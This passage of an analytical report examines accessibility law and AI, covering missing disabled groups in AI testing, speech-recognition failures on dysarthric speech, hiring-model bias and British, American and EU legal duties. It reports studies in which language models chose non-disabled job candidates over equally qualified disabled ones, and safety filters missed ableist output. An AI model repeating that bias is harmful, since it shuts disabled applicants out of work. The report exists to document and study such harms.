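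| Schools' accessibility plans | School inspections | 23% of parents and 51% of professionals thought the plans had improved access (2019) |

The vehicle standards worked well because an operator cannot run a bus or train without showing that it complies, and because operators had years to replace old vehicles. A taxi driver who refuses a guide dog, by contrast, may never be prosecuted. School plans are closest to the forward planning that the anticipatory duty encourages, but parents and pupils often did not know their school had one.

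### Does Britain need an Accessibility Act?

Lawson argued in 2025 that Britain should keep the anticipatory duty and add a separate Accessibility Act. The Equality Act leaves most enforcement to individuals, and it does not generally cover manufacturers. Some shops, for example, use touch-screen card readers that blind customers cannot operate. A customer may have a claim against the shop, but not against the company that designed the reader, even though a better design could remove the barrier from thousands of shops.

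She takes much of her model from the Accessible Canada Act of 2019, which aims to remove barriers by 2040. Organisations under federal control must consult disabled people, publish accessibility plans and report on progress. They must also comply with any accessibility regulations and have a way to receive complaints. An Accessibility Commissioner can inspect them, order changes and impose large fines. A separate body writes the standards, and most of its board members must be disabled people.

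The European Accessibility Act, an EU directive that took effect in June 2025, focuses on products and digital services, including computers, smartphones, cash machines, e-readers, online shops and consumer banking. Manufacturers must design their products to meet accessibility requirements, and importers and distributors also have duties. Authorities can order a product off the market if the company does not fix it in time. The law sets out what a product must allow people to do and leaves technical details to standards that can change. Companies can rely on defences of disproportionate burden and fundamental alteration, and very small service providers are exempt.

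Lawson's article appeared weeks after the directive took effect, so her case rests on the directive's design, not its results. She points out that British manufacturers are now accountable to disabled customers in the EU for inaccessible products, but not to those in Britain.

Under her proposal, public bodies and private service providers would publish accessibility plans, with simpler ones for small firms. Ministers could make binding regulations for manufacturers and importers as well as service providers. An Accessibility Ombud with its own protected budget would monitor compliance and handle complaints at little or no cost to complainants. Breaking a regulation could create a presumption that an organisation had failed to make reasonable adjustments, which would make the existing duty easier to enforce. Norway already treats breaches of its accessibility standards as discrimination.

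The British evidence supports some parts of this plan better than others. Public bodies fixed websites when officials tested them and reported the faults, but school plans achieved much less, so a new requirement to write plans could produce many documents and little access unless somebody checks the results. Canada's Act also has gaps. It leaves transport, broadcasting and telecommunications to separate regulators, and critics complain that it sets no deadlines for introducing standards. Lawson's Ombud would need enough money to avoid the EHRC's problems, and a government could still cut a protected budget.

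## Who is missing from AI testing, and what harm follows?

A shopkeeper can see that a step keeps out wheelchair users, but a developer has to test a speech recognition system to find out whose words it gets wrong. Tests of AI systems cover only the people whose voices, faces or CVs they include, so a system can fail many members of a small group and still score well.

Subgroup testing measures errors separately for each group as well as on average, so it would reveal such a failure. But it works only if the test includes enough members of the group and records which people belong to it. Ordinary decisions about data can leave a test without either.

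### How do groups drop out of tests?

The simplest reason is small numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of a system's users belong to a group for whom it is wrong 40% of the time, and that it is wrong 5% of the time for everyone else. The average error rate is 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.35%, from which a developer would have no reason to suspect a problem. A developer trying to lower the average would also have little incentive to fix the problem, because cutting the group's error rate from 40% to 5% would lower the average by 0.35 percentage points, while cutting everyone else's from 5% to 4.6% would lower it by 0.40.

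If a group makes up 1% of users, a random sample of 100 users has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including no one from it. A sample that includes a few members may still be too small to reveal a problem. If a developer tests ten members and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, the upper limit at 95% confidence, because a system that fails 26% of the time will pass ten tests in a row about once in 20 attempts.

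| Tests on members of the group, with no failures | Failure rate that remains possible (95% confidence) | Random users needed, on average, to find that many members of a 1% group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | up to 26% | 1,000 |
| 30 | up to 10% | 3,000 |
| 59 | up to 5% | 5,900 |
| 299 | up to 1% | 29,900 |

Frequent failures are much easier to find than rare ones. If the true failure rate for a group is 40%, ten tests on its members will show at least one failure more than 99% of the time. A developer who recruits ten people from the group can therefore catch the most frequent failures, but can't rule out rarer ones.

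Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, compared image datasets used to develop self-driving cars, including KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. These datasets label people as pedestrians without noting whether they use a wheelchair, walker or cane. Some of the images may well show wheelchair users, but however large the dataset, a developer cannot use its labels to calculate how often a system misses one.

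Employers may leave disability out of their data to prevent discrimination. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) explains that this fails because a hiring system can still infer disability from other information, such as a gap in work history that may reflect an illness. Without disability data, the employer also cannot check whether the system treats disabled applicants worse.

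Filtering data can also leave people out of testing, even in a study of an under-tested group. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, September 2025) tested speech recognition on people with dysarthria, a disorder in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech unclear. The researchers kept 732 of 3,154 recordings, mainly because they excluded anything shorter than three words, a sensible choice for studying connected speech. But the discarded recordings included words such as "yes", "no" and "stop", and people often control devices at home with short commands like these, so the study may have missed one of the main ways people with dysarthria use speech recognition.

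People whom a service shuts out are also missing from its data. *Navigating Toward AI* (Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman, 2026) reports on a 2025 American Foundation for the Blind survey of 1,735 American adults about AI and transport. Of the 159 respondents with physical disabilities, only nine had ever ridden in a self-driving car. Most current models have no ramp and no way for passengers to secure a wheelchair by themselves. The researchers therefore left people with physical disabilities out of the questions about riders' experience, although 68 of the 159 did not drive and might have benefited greatly from an accessible car. A company that surveys only its passengers will have the same gap, so the researchers want designers to consult people who cannot get into the cars.

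Finally, a single "disability" category can combine people with very different needs. In 2024 Sharma, Hade and Tian, in *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, put people with wheelchairs, scooters, walkers, crutches and canes into one class. All five detection systems they trained did better on this class than on children, older people or other pedestrians. When Liu and colleagues separated the mobility aids, the best score for finding and classifying people correctly was 72 out of 100 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs and 14 for cane users. The two experiments used different images, so their scores are not directly comparable, but a good result for "disabled pedestrians" could hide a poor one for cane users.

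Even people who use the same mobility aid may differ too much to be treated as one group. In *Passable for Whom?*, Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a survey in which 135 users of canes, walkers, scooters and wheelchairs looked at the same 50 photographs of pavements and said whether they could get past, giving 8,883 judgments. At least 80% of an aid's users gave the same answer in only 36 of the 260 combinations of aid and photograph. Among cane users, a person's general tendency to answer yes or no explained more of the variation in answers than the photograph did.

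### Whose speech do systems get wrong?

Dysarthria is common among people with cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease and motor neurone disease, and after a stroke. Many people with dysarthria also have difficulty using their hands, so voice control may be the most practical way for them to operate a phone or a light switch. Alsayegh and Masood measured the word error rate of eight commercial services transcribing eight speakers with dysarthria. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Leading systems score below 5% on typical speech. The table gives the results for four of the services, and the results for the other four fell within the same ranges.

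| Service | Mild dysarthria | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| Whisper | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

Most of these services are good enough for people with mild dysarthria, but all of them got at least half the words wrong for people with severe dysarthria. Averaged over all 732 recordings, Whisper's error rate would be about 27%, which does not match the rate for any of the three groups. Among the four people with severe dysarthria, the average error across all eight services ranged from 49% for one person to 78% for another. The study shows that severe failures occur, but it had too few speakers to show how common they are, and the companies may have improved their services since.

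A larger study, *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026), supports this pattern. It tested 25 recent systems on 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project, the largest collection of dysarthric speech. The best system had a word error rate of 13.4%. Errors rose sharply with the severity of the dysarthria, and most steeply for people with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. The project has recorded 959 people with five conditions, but deafness is not one of them, and the recordings in this test included nobody who had had a stroke.

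Different types of stammering cause different problems for speech recognition. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) distinguishes five types, including blocks, in which no sound comes out, and prolongations, in which a sound goes on too long. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech AI, traces some of the errors to rules in the software. Programs that detect whether someone is talking can mistake a stammerer's pause for silence, and the language model that tidies the transcript may "correct" repeated words. Voice assistants also cut off people with dementia, who may need to pause mid-sentence to plan the rest. If the software has a fixed limit on how long a pause can last, more recordings alone will not help, and a developer would have to change that limit or let users set it.

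### How do language models treat disabled job applicants?

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 language models make hiring decisions in 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment. They created candidate profiles with measured qualifications and a stated gender, race and disability status. Some of the models had gone through alignment, the later stage of training that adapts them to people's instructions and preferences. These models selected women 13% more often than equally qualified men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

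Human employers penalise disabled applicants much more than the models do. When researchers sent employers matched applications in earlier experiments, disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses. The comparison is rough, because a simulated choice between profiles differs from an employer's reply, but it suggests that a model could treat disabled applicants better than the recruiter it replaces. However, the models' penalty may be more widespread, since many employers could use the same few models.

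Alignment more than doubled the disability penalty while increasing the advantages for women and Black candidates. Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in Olmo 3, the only model family in their study whose training data is fully public. Disability appeared in 4.6% of the safety examples in that data, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider among examples that argued for equal standing, which were 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race. If these examples teach a model which groups to treat fairly, a group that appears in them less often would benefit less. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation in one model family.

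In a stricter experiment, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, showed five models three candidates with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. The candidates differed only in whether they answered "yes", "no" or "prefer not to say" to the disability question that many employers ask. Across 102,000 samples, every model most often chose the candidate who answered no, so declining to answer also put candidates at a disadvantage. One model's explanation was that the non-disabled candidate had built a career "without needing accommodations" and might adapt better. Because the candidates were otherwise identical, even a slight preference could decide the choice, and the effect on real applicants would rarely be this large.

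Tools that check a model's output may also miss harm to disabled people. *ABLEIST* (2025) reports that every model tested produced demeaning or stereotyped content about disabled people in hiring conversations. Two widely used safety filters, Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged none of it.

Test results also go out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran 24,024 paired tests on each of 14 models released over three years, and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between older and newer models. An employer that checked its screening tool two years ago may know little about the version it uses now.

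### Whom do cameras miss?

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the systems scored so badly on cane users mainly because they confused them with pedestrians who had no mobility aid. A car making this mistake would still have detected a person, but it might not have allowed them extra time to cross. The images came from a single car park, where graduate students posed with mobility aids. Real wheelchair and cane users may move differently, so the results are only a rough guide to how a car would perform on a street.

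Better images are scarce. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions* (2025) describes one collection of more than 17,000 images from hospitals and other indoor places, and another of 5,819 images. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) tested whether software for accessible self-driving vehicles could tell manual wheelchairs from powered ones. Every model recognised powered chairs less reliably, but the test had only 194 images, 47 of them of powered chairs, which was too few to show with confidence which model was best. The paper also warns that a system with a fixed list of categories can confidently mislabel a mobility aid that is not on the list.

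Age and skin colour can also affect how well AI detects people. A 2023 study covered in Biometric Update's *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions* found that eight pedestrian detectors were 19.67% more accurate for adults than for children, and 7.52% better at detecting people with light skin than people with dark skin. The detectors were research models, so the figures do not describe any particular car on the road.

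Face recognition has a larger gap. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias*, older open-source programs failed to find a face in 0.28% of cases for people with the lightest skin and 24.34% for people with the darkest. These failures can also distort tests of matching accuracy, because a developer who counts only the photographs in which the system found a face leaves out the people it missed.

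Some failures affect only people who belong to two categories at once. *Keep the beard*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes a test of six recognition systems on pictures that researchers had altered, for example by adding a hat or make-up. Amazon's system could recognise people in sunglasses unless they were East Asian. Separate tests for sunglasses and for ethnicity could have hidden this failure, because each could have produced a reasonable average.

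People with facial differences, such as scars, birthmarks or conditions that change the shape of the face, have reported similar problems. In a late-2024 survey by a campaign group, described in Face Equality International's *Facial recognition and the facial difference community*, 32% of those who had tried to post pictures or videos of their face on social media had run into difficulties. People with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond, but the consequences can be serious even if the problem is less common than that. In *Failures in Face Recognition*, the security expert Schneier summarises a *WIRED* report about people who could not use public or financial services because software failed to verify their faces. He blames engineers who considered too narrow a range of faces, and argues that every such service needs an easy alternative.

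Recognition errors can also lead the police to the wrong person. By March 2026 there had been at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition errors, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One man, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in custody for an assault he did not commit. The software was only one cause, because police officers decided to act on the match.

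### What narrows the gap?

The strongest evidence that developers can fix such failures comes from speech recognition. Moure and colleagues trained Voxtral, an existing speech model, further on recordings of people with dysarthria and tested it on people who were not in those recordings. Its word error rate fell from 13.9% to 6.7%, and a smaller model's fell from 30.2% to 20.4%. The researchers concluded that the models had performed poorly because their training data lacked similar speech, rather than because of a fundamental limit.

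They also tried a much easier fix, describing the speaker's condition in the instructions to the model. Across ten models, adding a diagnosis and clinicians' ratings of the person's speech made little difference or made the transcripts worse. Details from a different speaker worked no worse than the correct ones. Alsayegh and Masood had slightly more success with instructions to transcribe word for word, which cut GPT-4o's errors on severe dysarthria from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly by stopping it from switching into other languages. Google's Gemini models showed no consistent benefit, and users would still have found most of these transcripts useless.

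Artificial data can help when real images are scarce. *WheelPose* (2024) trained software on computer-generated pictures of wheelchair users. Earlier software had sometimes placed a person's hidden legs on the wheels of the chair or on an elbow. The new training produced more sensible guesses, but it also caused the software to sometimes detect a person in an empty wheelchair. A developer who adds data for one group should therefore test the whole system again.

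More data about a group will not settle differences between its members, but a system can do better by asking each person. Maia and colleagues built a model that predicts whether a particular person could get past an obstacle on a pavement. They measured its accuracy with the Brier score, which shows how far predictions are from people's actual answers, so a lower score is better. Knowing only the person's mobility aid, the model scored 0.550. After the person had answered questions about eight pictures, it scored 0.479 on new ones. That was better than the 0.514 scored by predictions based on how other users of the same aid had judged those same new pictures. The method still depends on advance work, because someone has to build in a way for people to give their answers, much as the benefits office in the EHRC's example needed a way to record that a man reads Braille.

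Recruiting disabled people to test a system takes effort. The pavement survey recruited through disability organisations for two months, and researchers had to remove 5,239 fraudulent sign-ups, which paid studies of disabled people tend to attract. Maia and colleagues note that the median study at two leading conferences on computing and accessibility has 13 participants. If 13 people each try a system once without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 21%.

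### Do published evaluations report results by group?

Some tests of AI systems look for bias, but they concentrate on race and gender. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, observed that most research on fairness in AI had left out disability. Five years later, the same seems to be true of research on hiring, one of the most heavily studied uses. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, compare their work with nine earlier studies of language models in recruitment. Only one of the nine varied information about disability, although the list is a selection, not a full survey. Their own experiment rewrote 2,484 CVs to suggest different genders and ethnic groups, including Arab applicants, whom earlier studies had rarely covered, but it did not test disability either.

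A good result for one group is little evidence of a good result for another. An employer that checked the models studied by Wang and colleagues only for bias against women and Black applicants would have found none and missed the penalty for disabled applicants.

Most of this evidence comes from university researchers, who can publish unflattering results more freely than the companies that sell the systems. There seems to be no systematic count of how often developers report errors by group when they release a model. Some may run such tests and keep the results private. An employer or council choosing a system would then have only the average error rate, unless it asked for the results by group or ran its own tests.

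## Does disability law already bind AI developers and deployers?

Neither the Equality Act nor the ADA mentions AI, so an organisation's duties depend on what it does with a system. Suppose a speech recognition model gets half the words wrong for callers with severe dysarthria. A bank that uses the model to answer its telephones is a deployer serving the public. A company that offers its own model to anyone as a voice assistant is both developer and deployer. A developer that only licenses the model to banks never deals with the callers. Employers owe job applicants different duties from those a bank owes its customers.

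| Position | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer serving the public | Anticipatory duty | Duties to communicate effectively and to modify policies |
| Developer offering its own assistant to the public | Anticipatory duty | Depends on the court, if the company has no physical premises |
| Developer that only sells to other organisations | No duty to the people affected, unless it causes or knowingly helps a breach, or acts as an agent | Generally none, but possible liability as an employer's agent |
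| Employer using a hiring tool | Reactive duty, and the ban on indirect discrimination | Ban on criteria that screen out disabled people, and accommodation, usually on request |

### When is an AI system a "practice"?

The bank owes the usual anticipatory duty. Binns and Kirkham point out that people keep their obligations under the Equality Act when they let a computer make a decision, and Palmirotta (2025), in *Disruptive, yet inclusive AI*, takes the same view of employers under EU law.

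A caller with dysarthria would normally have to identify a provision, criterion or practice. The model is only software, so the practice is what the bank does with it, such as making callers speak to the assistant before they can reach a member of staff. An employer that interviews only applicants who score above 70 is applying a criterion. After *Finnigan*, a court should describe the practice as callers experience it, so the bank could not define it as "helping callers quickly".

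A single error by an AI system may not count as a practice. In *Ishola v Transport for London* (2020), an employment case, the Court of Appeal held that a practice is the way things generally are or will be done. An automated telephone line that regularly fails to recognise the words of people with slurred speech meets that test, but a chatbot that once gives a blind customer the wrong opening hours probably does not. Because the same model can give different answers to the same input, a claimant may need to test it repeatedly to show that an error is regular.

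Claimants do not have to explain why a model fails. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a test to apply for promotion. Ethnic minority and older candidates passed less often, and nobody could find out why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage, but not why. Binns and Kirkham think this matters for AI because a model's score may be impossible to explain. *Essop* was about indirect discrimination, but the adjustment duty also depends on the disadvantage, not the reason for it.

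The bank can often comply without changing the model. It could let callers press a key to reach a person, or offer the same help by text.

### Which deployers must check for bias first?

Public bodies have to do more than avoid putting people at a disadvantage. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), Edward Bridges challenged the police's use of live facial recognition to compare faces in Cardiff crowds with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal allowed his appeal, partly because the force had breached the public sector equality duty. The force had never tried to find out, through its own tests or anyone else's, whether the software made more mistakes for people of a particular race or sex.

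The manufacturer kept details of its training data confidential. The court understood why, but held that the police could not delegate their duty to a supplier or treat commercial secrecy as an excuse. Having an officer check each match was not enough either. The force also had little data of its own, because it deleted the faces that matched nobody and so did not know whom it had scanned. It breached its duty by failing to check whether the software was biased, though the court made no finding that it was.

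*Bridges* concerned race and sex, but the same duty covers disability, so a police force should also ask how its software treats people with facial differences. The duty does not bind most companies, because section 149 of the Equality Act applies only to public authorities and to private organisations exercising public functions, such as running a prison. The software's manufacturer did not have this duty, and a supermarket using the same cameras at its doors would not have it either.

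Binns and Kirkham argue that private companies have an "implicit duty" to evaluate AI systems, since any company that does not investigate will almost inevitably break the law somewhere. This is good advice, but "duty" is too strong a word, because nobody can sue a bank merely for failing to test its telephone assistant.

### What if the service is the AI?

A company that offers a chatbot to the public provides a service, so it must think in advance about blind people whose screen-reading software cannot read the app and people with dysarthria whose speech the voice mode cannot recognise. The Act leaves courts to decide how far it applies to services run from abroad, which matters because the largest chatbot companies are American.

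Binns and Kirkham infer from the exception for fundamental alterations that a company whose service is intrinsically AI-based probably does not have to offer an alternative. They draw on *Edwards v Flamingo Land* (2013), in which the Court of Appeal held that a restaurant did not have to start selling takeaways, even if a disabled customer could not get its food any other way. A company selling an AI tutor, for example, would not have to hire human tutors, but an airline that uses a chatbot to sell flights could not rely on the exception, because its service is air travel.

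They are probably right about human tutors, but the limit excuses only steps that would change what the service is. The service would still be an AI tutor if it let pupils type instead of speak, waited longer before interrupting, or was trained on dysarthric speech. Some of these steps may be too expensive for a small firm, but that bears on whether they are reasonable, and once a claimant has named a plausible step, the firm has to prove that it is unreasonable.

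Much also depends on how a court describes the service. The Royal Bank of Scotland failed to persuade the Court of Appeal that its branch provided six separate services, and the University of Bristol failed to persuade the High Court that speaking was part of what its interviews tested. If a company advertises "AI legal advice", a court could likewise treat legal advice as the service and AI as the method of delivering it. British courts do not seem to have decided the point.

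### Can the person affected sue the developer?

The developer that only licenses its model to the bank is in the position of a manufacturer. Designing and making products falls outside the services duty because it is not in itself a service to the public. Selling goods to the public does count as providing a service under the Act, but the duty covers the selling, not the goods. A bookshop must help a blind customer find and buy a novel, but neither the shop nor the publisher has to produce a large-print edition.

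It makes little difference whether an AI model counts as goods or, when customers use it over the internet, as a service. A developer that sells access to anyone who signs up may well owe an anticipatory duty to its own customers, such as a blind programmer who can't read its documentation. But the person with dysarthria is the bank's customer, not the developer's.

Section 111 of the Equality Act 2010 is the most promising route to holding AI developers liable. It prohibits a person from instructing, causing or inducing someone else to breach the Act, and an inducement can be indirect. Binns and Kirkham warn that it could apply to experts who give inaccurate advice, and they think designers of discriminatory AI could face penalties. A developer might be at risk if it told banks they did not need to offer callers a human alternative. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can bring a claim,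 as can the people harmed, whether or not the breach happens. In principle, the Commission could therefore act before a bank had turned away any callers.

Two conditions make section 111 hard to use against a developer. First, the developer must be in a position to discriminate unlawfully against the deployer itself. Parliament seems to have had employers and service providers in mind, and a developer's customer is usually a company. The Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted in 2015 that a company can sometimes be the victim of discrimination, so a claimant might still meet this condition. Second, the claimant must prove causation. In 2024 the same tribunal rejected a barrister's claim that the charity Stonewall had caused her chambers to discriminate against her. It held that she had to show more than that the discrimination would not have happened without Stonewall's complaint, because it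 must also be fair to hold the person liable. A developer could answer that the bank decided how to use the model and whether to offer an alternative.

Section 112 prohibits knowingly helping someone to breach the Act. A developer might be liable if it has test results showing that its model fails callers with dysarthria and knows that a bank offers them no other option. But it can rely on the bank's assurance that this use of the model is lawful, if that reliance is reasonable. The knowledge requirement also discourages testing, since a developer that never tests its model on people with dysarthria is less likely to be liable than one that does.

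An agent can be liable for discriminating on behalf of its principal. The Court of Appeal held in 2014 that "agent" has its ordinary common-law meaning in discrimination law, and that people working for a contractor are not agents of the contractor's customer merely because they do the customer's work. A software supplier would therefore usually have a good defence to a claim that it acted as its customer's agent.

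### Why do hiring tools get lighter treatment?

Binns and Kirkham imagine an employer that uses AI to score video interviews. The system was trained on data from past recruits, few of whom had speech impairments, and it marks down applicants who speak differently. Because this is recruitment, the employer has only the reactive duty and does not have to plan for such applicants, as a provider of services to the public would.

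That duty depends on what the employer knew or should have known, and automation makes knowledge harder to prove. A human interviewer would hear an applicant's stammer, but if software rejects the applicant and nobody watches the video, the employer could argue that it never knew. The applicant would reply that the employer had the recording and should have expected some candidates to stammer. The second point is an argument for an anticipatory duty, which employers do not owe. Services that find work for people seem to be an exception, because section 55 of the Act extends the services duty to them. A job-matching website may therefore have to plan ahead, even though the employers who advertise on it do not.

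Applicants could also claim indirect discrimination, which does not depend on the employer's knowledge, though the employer can try to justify the tool. If the software marked them down for slow speech or a gap in a CV, they could claim for discrimination arising from disability. Binns and Kirkham consider this claim powerful against AI because the link between the disability and what was marked down can be loose, and applicants do not need to compare their treatment with anyone else's. But the employer must at least have had reason to know of the disability.

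### Does disability need its own approach to AI fairness?

For race and sex, the law broadly requires equal treatment whichever group someone belongs to. Favouring women over men is as unlawful as the reverse, with limited exceptions. Disability law, by contrast, protects only disabled people, so treating them more favourably is lawful, and reasonable adjustments often require it.

According to Binns and Kirkham, disability law changes which technical fixes a developer can use. One method uses data about protected characteristics only while building the model, for example to remove features that work against a group. Another also uses that data in the finished system, which then treats members of the group differently. The second method can be more accurate, but developers avoid it for fear of direct discrimination claims. Binns and Kirkham argue that this fear is misplaced for disability,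 and that an employer could lawfully adjust an applicant's score to allow for a speech impairment.

They also doubt that balanced training data can solve the problem, because disability takes so many forms, and they want systems to allow manual overrides.

General bias testing should include the same tests for disability as for race and sex, even though the argument about favourable treatment is sound in law. People the tests could not cover also need a way to bypass the system.

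### Does data protection law fill the gap?

Because few disabled people can afford to sue under the Equality Act, Binns and Kirkham propose using data protection law as well. It requires organisations to assess the risks, including discrimination, before using personal data in high-risk ways, and sometimes to consult the people affected. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal also found the police's assessment deficient. People can ask for a copy of their data, have it corrected, and contest significant decisions that a computer makes alone. An applicant with a speech impairment could obtain the recorded interview and its score and use them as evidence in a discrimination claim.

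An employer cannot easily use the common excuse that data protection law stops it from comparing results for disabled and non-disabled applicants. Disability is "special category" data, which organisations may use only on limited grounds, but one of those grounds is monitoring equality of opportunity.

Adjusting one person's result is harder. If a computer alone makes a significant decision using disability data, the organisation needs the person's explicit consent or a reason of substantial public interest. Job applicants' consent may not count, because they can rarely refuse an employer freely. The monitoring ground does not cover decisions about particular people. Equality law could therefore require an employer to allow for a speech impairment while data protection law forbids its automated system to do so. The employer could avoid this conflict by giving a human a real say in the decision.

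Since Binns and Kirkham wrote in 2021, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has relaxed the restrictions on fully automated decisions, with effect from February 2026. Previously an organisation could make significant decisions this way only with explicit consent, for a contract or under legal authority. Now it generally can if it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The stricter rules still apply when the decision uses disability data. An employer that wants its system to allow for disability therefore still faces the dilemma, while one whose system takes no account of disability now has more freedom.

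The proposal that charities bring cases for groups of people is also weaker than it looked. In Britain a charity can do this only for people who have authorised it, and in 2021 the government decided not to allow claims without authorisation. Later that year the Supreme Court rejected a claim against Google on behalf of millions of iPhone users, holding that each person's damage needed proof. The advance assessments have survived and may be the most useful part of the route, although organisations do not have to publish them.

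### Selection criteria in the United States

An American employer cannot defend a hiring tool by showing it did not know an applicant was disabled. Under the ADA's employment provisions, an employer may not use a test or hiring standard that excludes disabled people, or tends to, unless it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The ban protects a single disabled applicant as well as a whole class. A claim can therefore rest on one rejected applicant, without statistics about a group.

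In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces this part of the Act, gave the example of a chatbot that rejects applicants with long gaps in their employment history. Such a chatbot may screen out someone who stopped work for medical treatment. The EEOC later deleted its guidance on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, but the statute has not changed.

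It is harder to say whether the company that sells the tool is liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, which many large employers use, and every employer turned him down. He applied for one job at 12.55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. He alleges that personality tests and AI screening tools mark down people with his conditions.

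In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. The ADA and the main race, sex and age discrimination statutes all define "employer" to include an employer's agent. If employers let Workday's software reject applicants, they have delegated one of their traditional functions. Lin gave the example of a supplier that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who didn't know this would not be liable for intentional discrimination, so without agent liability nobody would be. She rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not adequately alleged that it found workers for employers.

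The disability claims have moved slowly. Lin dismissed one from another claimant, Jill Hughes, in March 2026 but let her amend it. In June Lin allowed the new version, which alleges that the software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that the dispute was over whether Hughes had permission to add this theory. Workday had not challenged whether the allegations were sufficient, so the ruling is little evidence of their strength. Lin also held that Workday could be directly liable under California law for screening it carried out from its headquarters there. Workday denies wrongdoing and told Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, that its technology "looks only at job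 qualifications". That would not answer Hughes's claim, because the software could treat a CV gap left by illness as a fact about qualifications.

The claimants now want to represent classes of applicants nationwide, including disabled people. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says it is a software vendor that made none of the decisions, and that each employer chose whether to enable the three disputed features and how to configure them. It also asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, arguing that there is no evidence the software scored most of them. Workday says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No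 court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

Lin's reasoning does not extend easily beyond hiring. Title III of the ADA, which covers businesses, applies to anyone who owns, leases or operates a place open to the public, and it has no similar wording about agents. A developer that licenses speech recognition to an American bank is therefore unlikely to have a duty to the bank's callers under Title III. Even a company with its own public chatbot may not be covered if it has no premises. A federal court in Massachusetts ruled in 2012 that Title III could cover Netflix's streaming service, but the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, held in 2015 that it did not.

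### A duty to look, in health care

The closest American rule to an anticipatory duty for AI applies to health care. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, on "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, from AI models to paper flowcharts. Hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding must not discriminate through these tools on grounds of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.

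Since May 2025 they have also had a continuing duty, even if no patient has complained, to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The department indicated that it would consider an organisation's size and resources, and whether the organisation had asked the developer about the tool. The rule binds developers only if they receive the funding themselves. Federal court rulings against the wider regulation in 2024 and 2025 concerned gender identity and left the disability requirements in place.

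However, the duty to look covers only tools with inputs that measure a protected characteristic, and many failures happen because a tool contains no information about disability. A model whose training scans include hardly any patients with spinal deformities may read their scans badly even though it doesn't use disability as an input. A hospital must not discriminate by using that model, but the rule does not require it to look for the problem.

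## Which AI laws already demand foresight about groups?

The American health rule requires hospitals to look for bias only in tools that use a protected characteristic as an input. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has no such restriction and requires developers to examine their systems for foreseeable risks, including discrimination, before selling them. However, this requirement covers only "high-risk" systems and does not apply until December 2027.

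Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Annex III lists fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Software that scores video interviews is high-risk because it is used in employment. The high-risk category also includes AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices. The bank's telephone assistant, which mishears callers with severe dysarthria, almost certainly isn't high-risk, because Annex III includes credit scoring but not customer service. The bank would have to tell callers that they were talking to a machine, but the Act would not make anyone check whose speech the assistant misheard. Software that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars falls largely outside the Act and is left to vehicle-approval law.

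### What EU developers must look for

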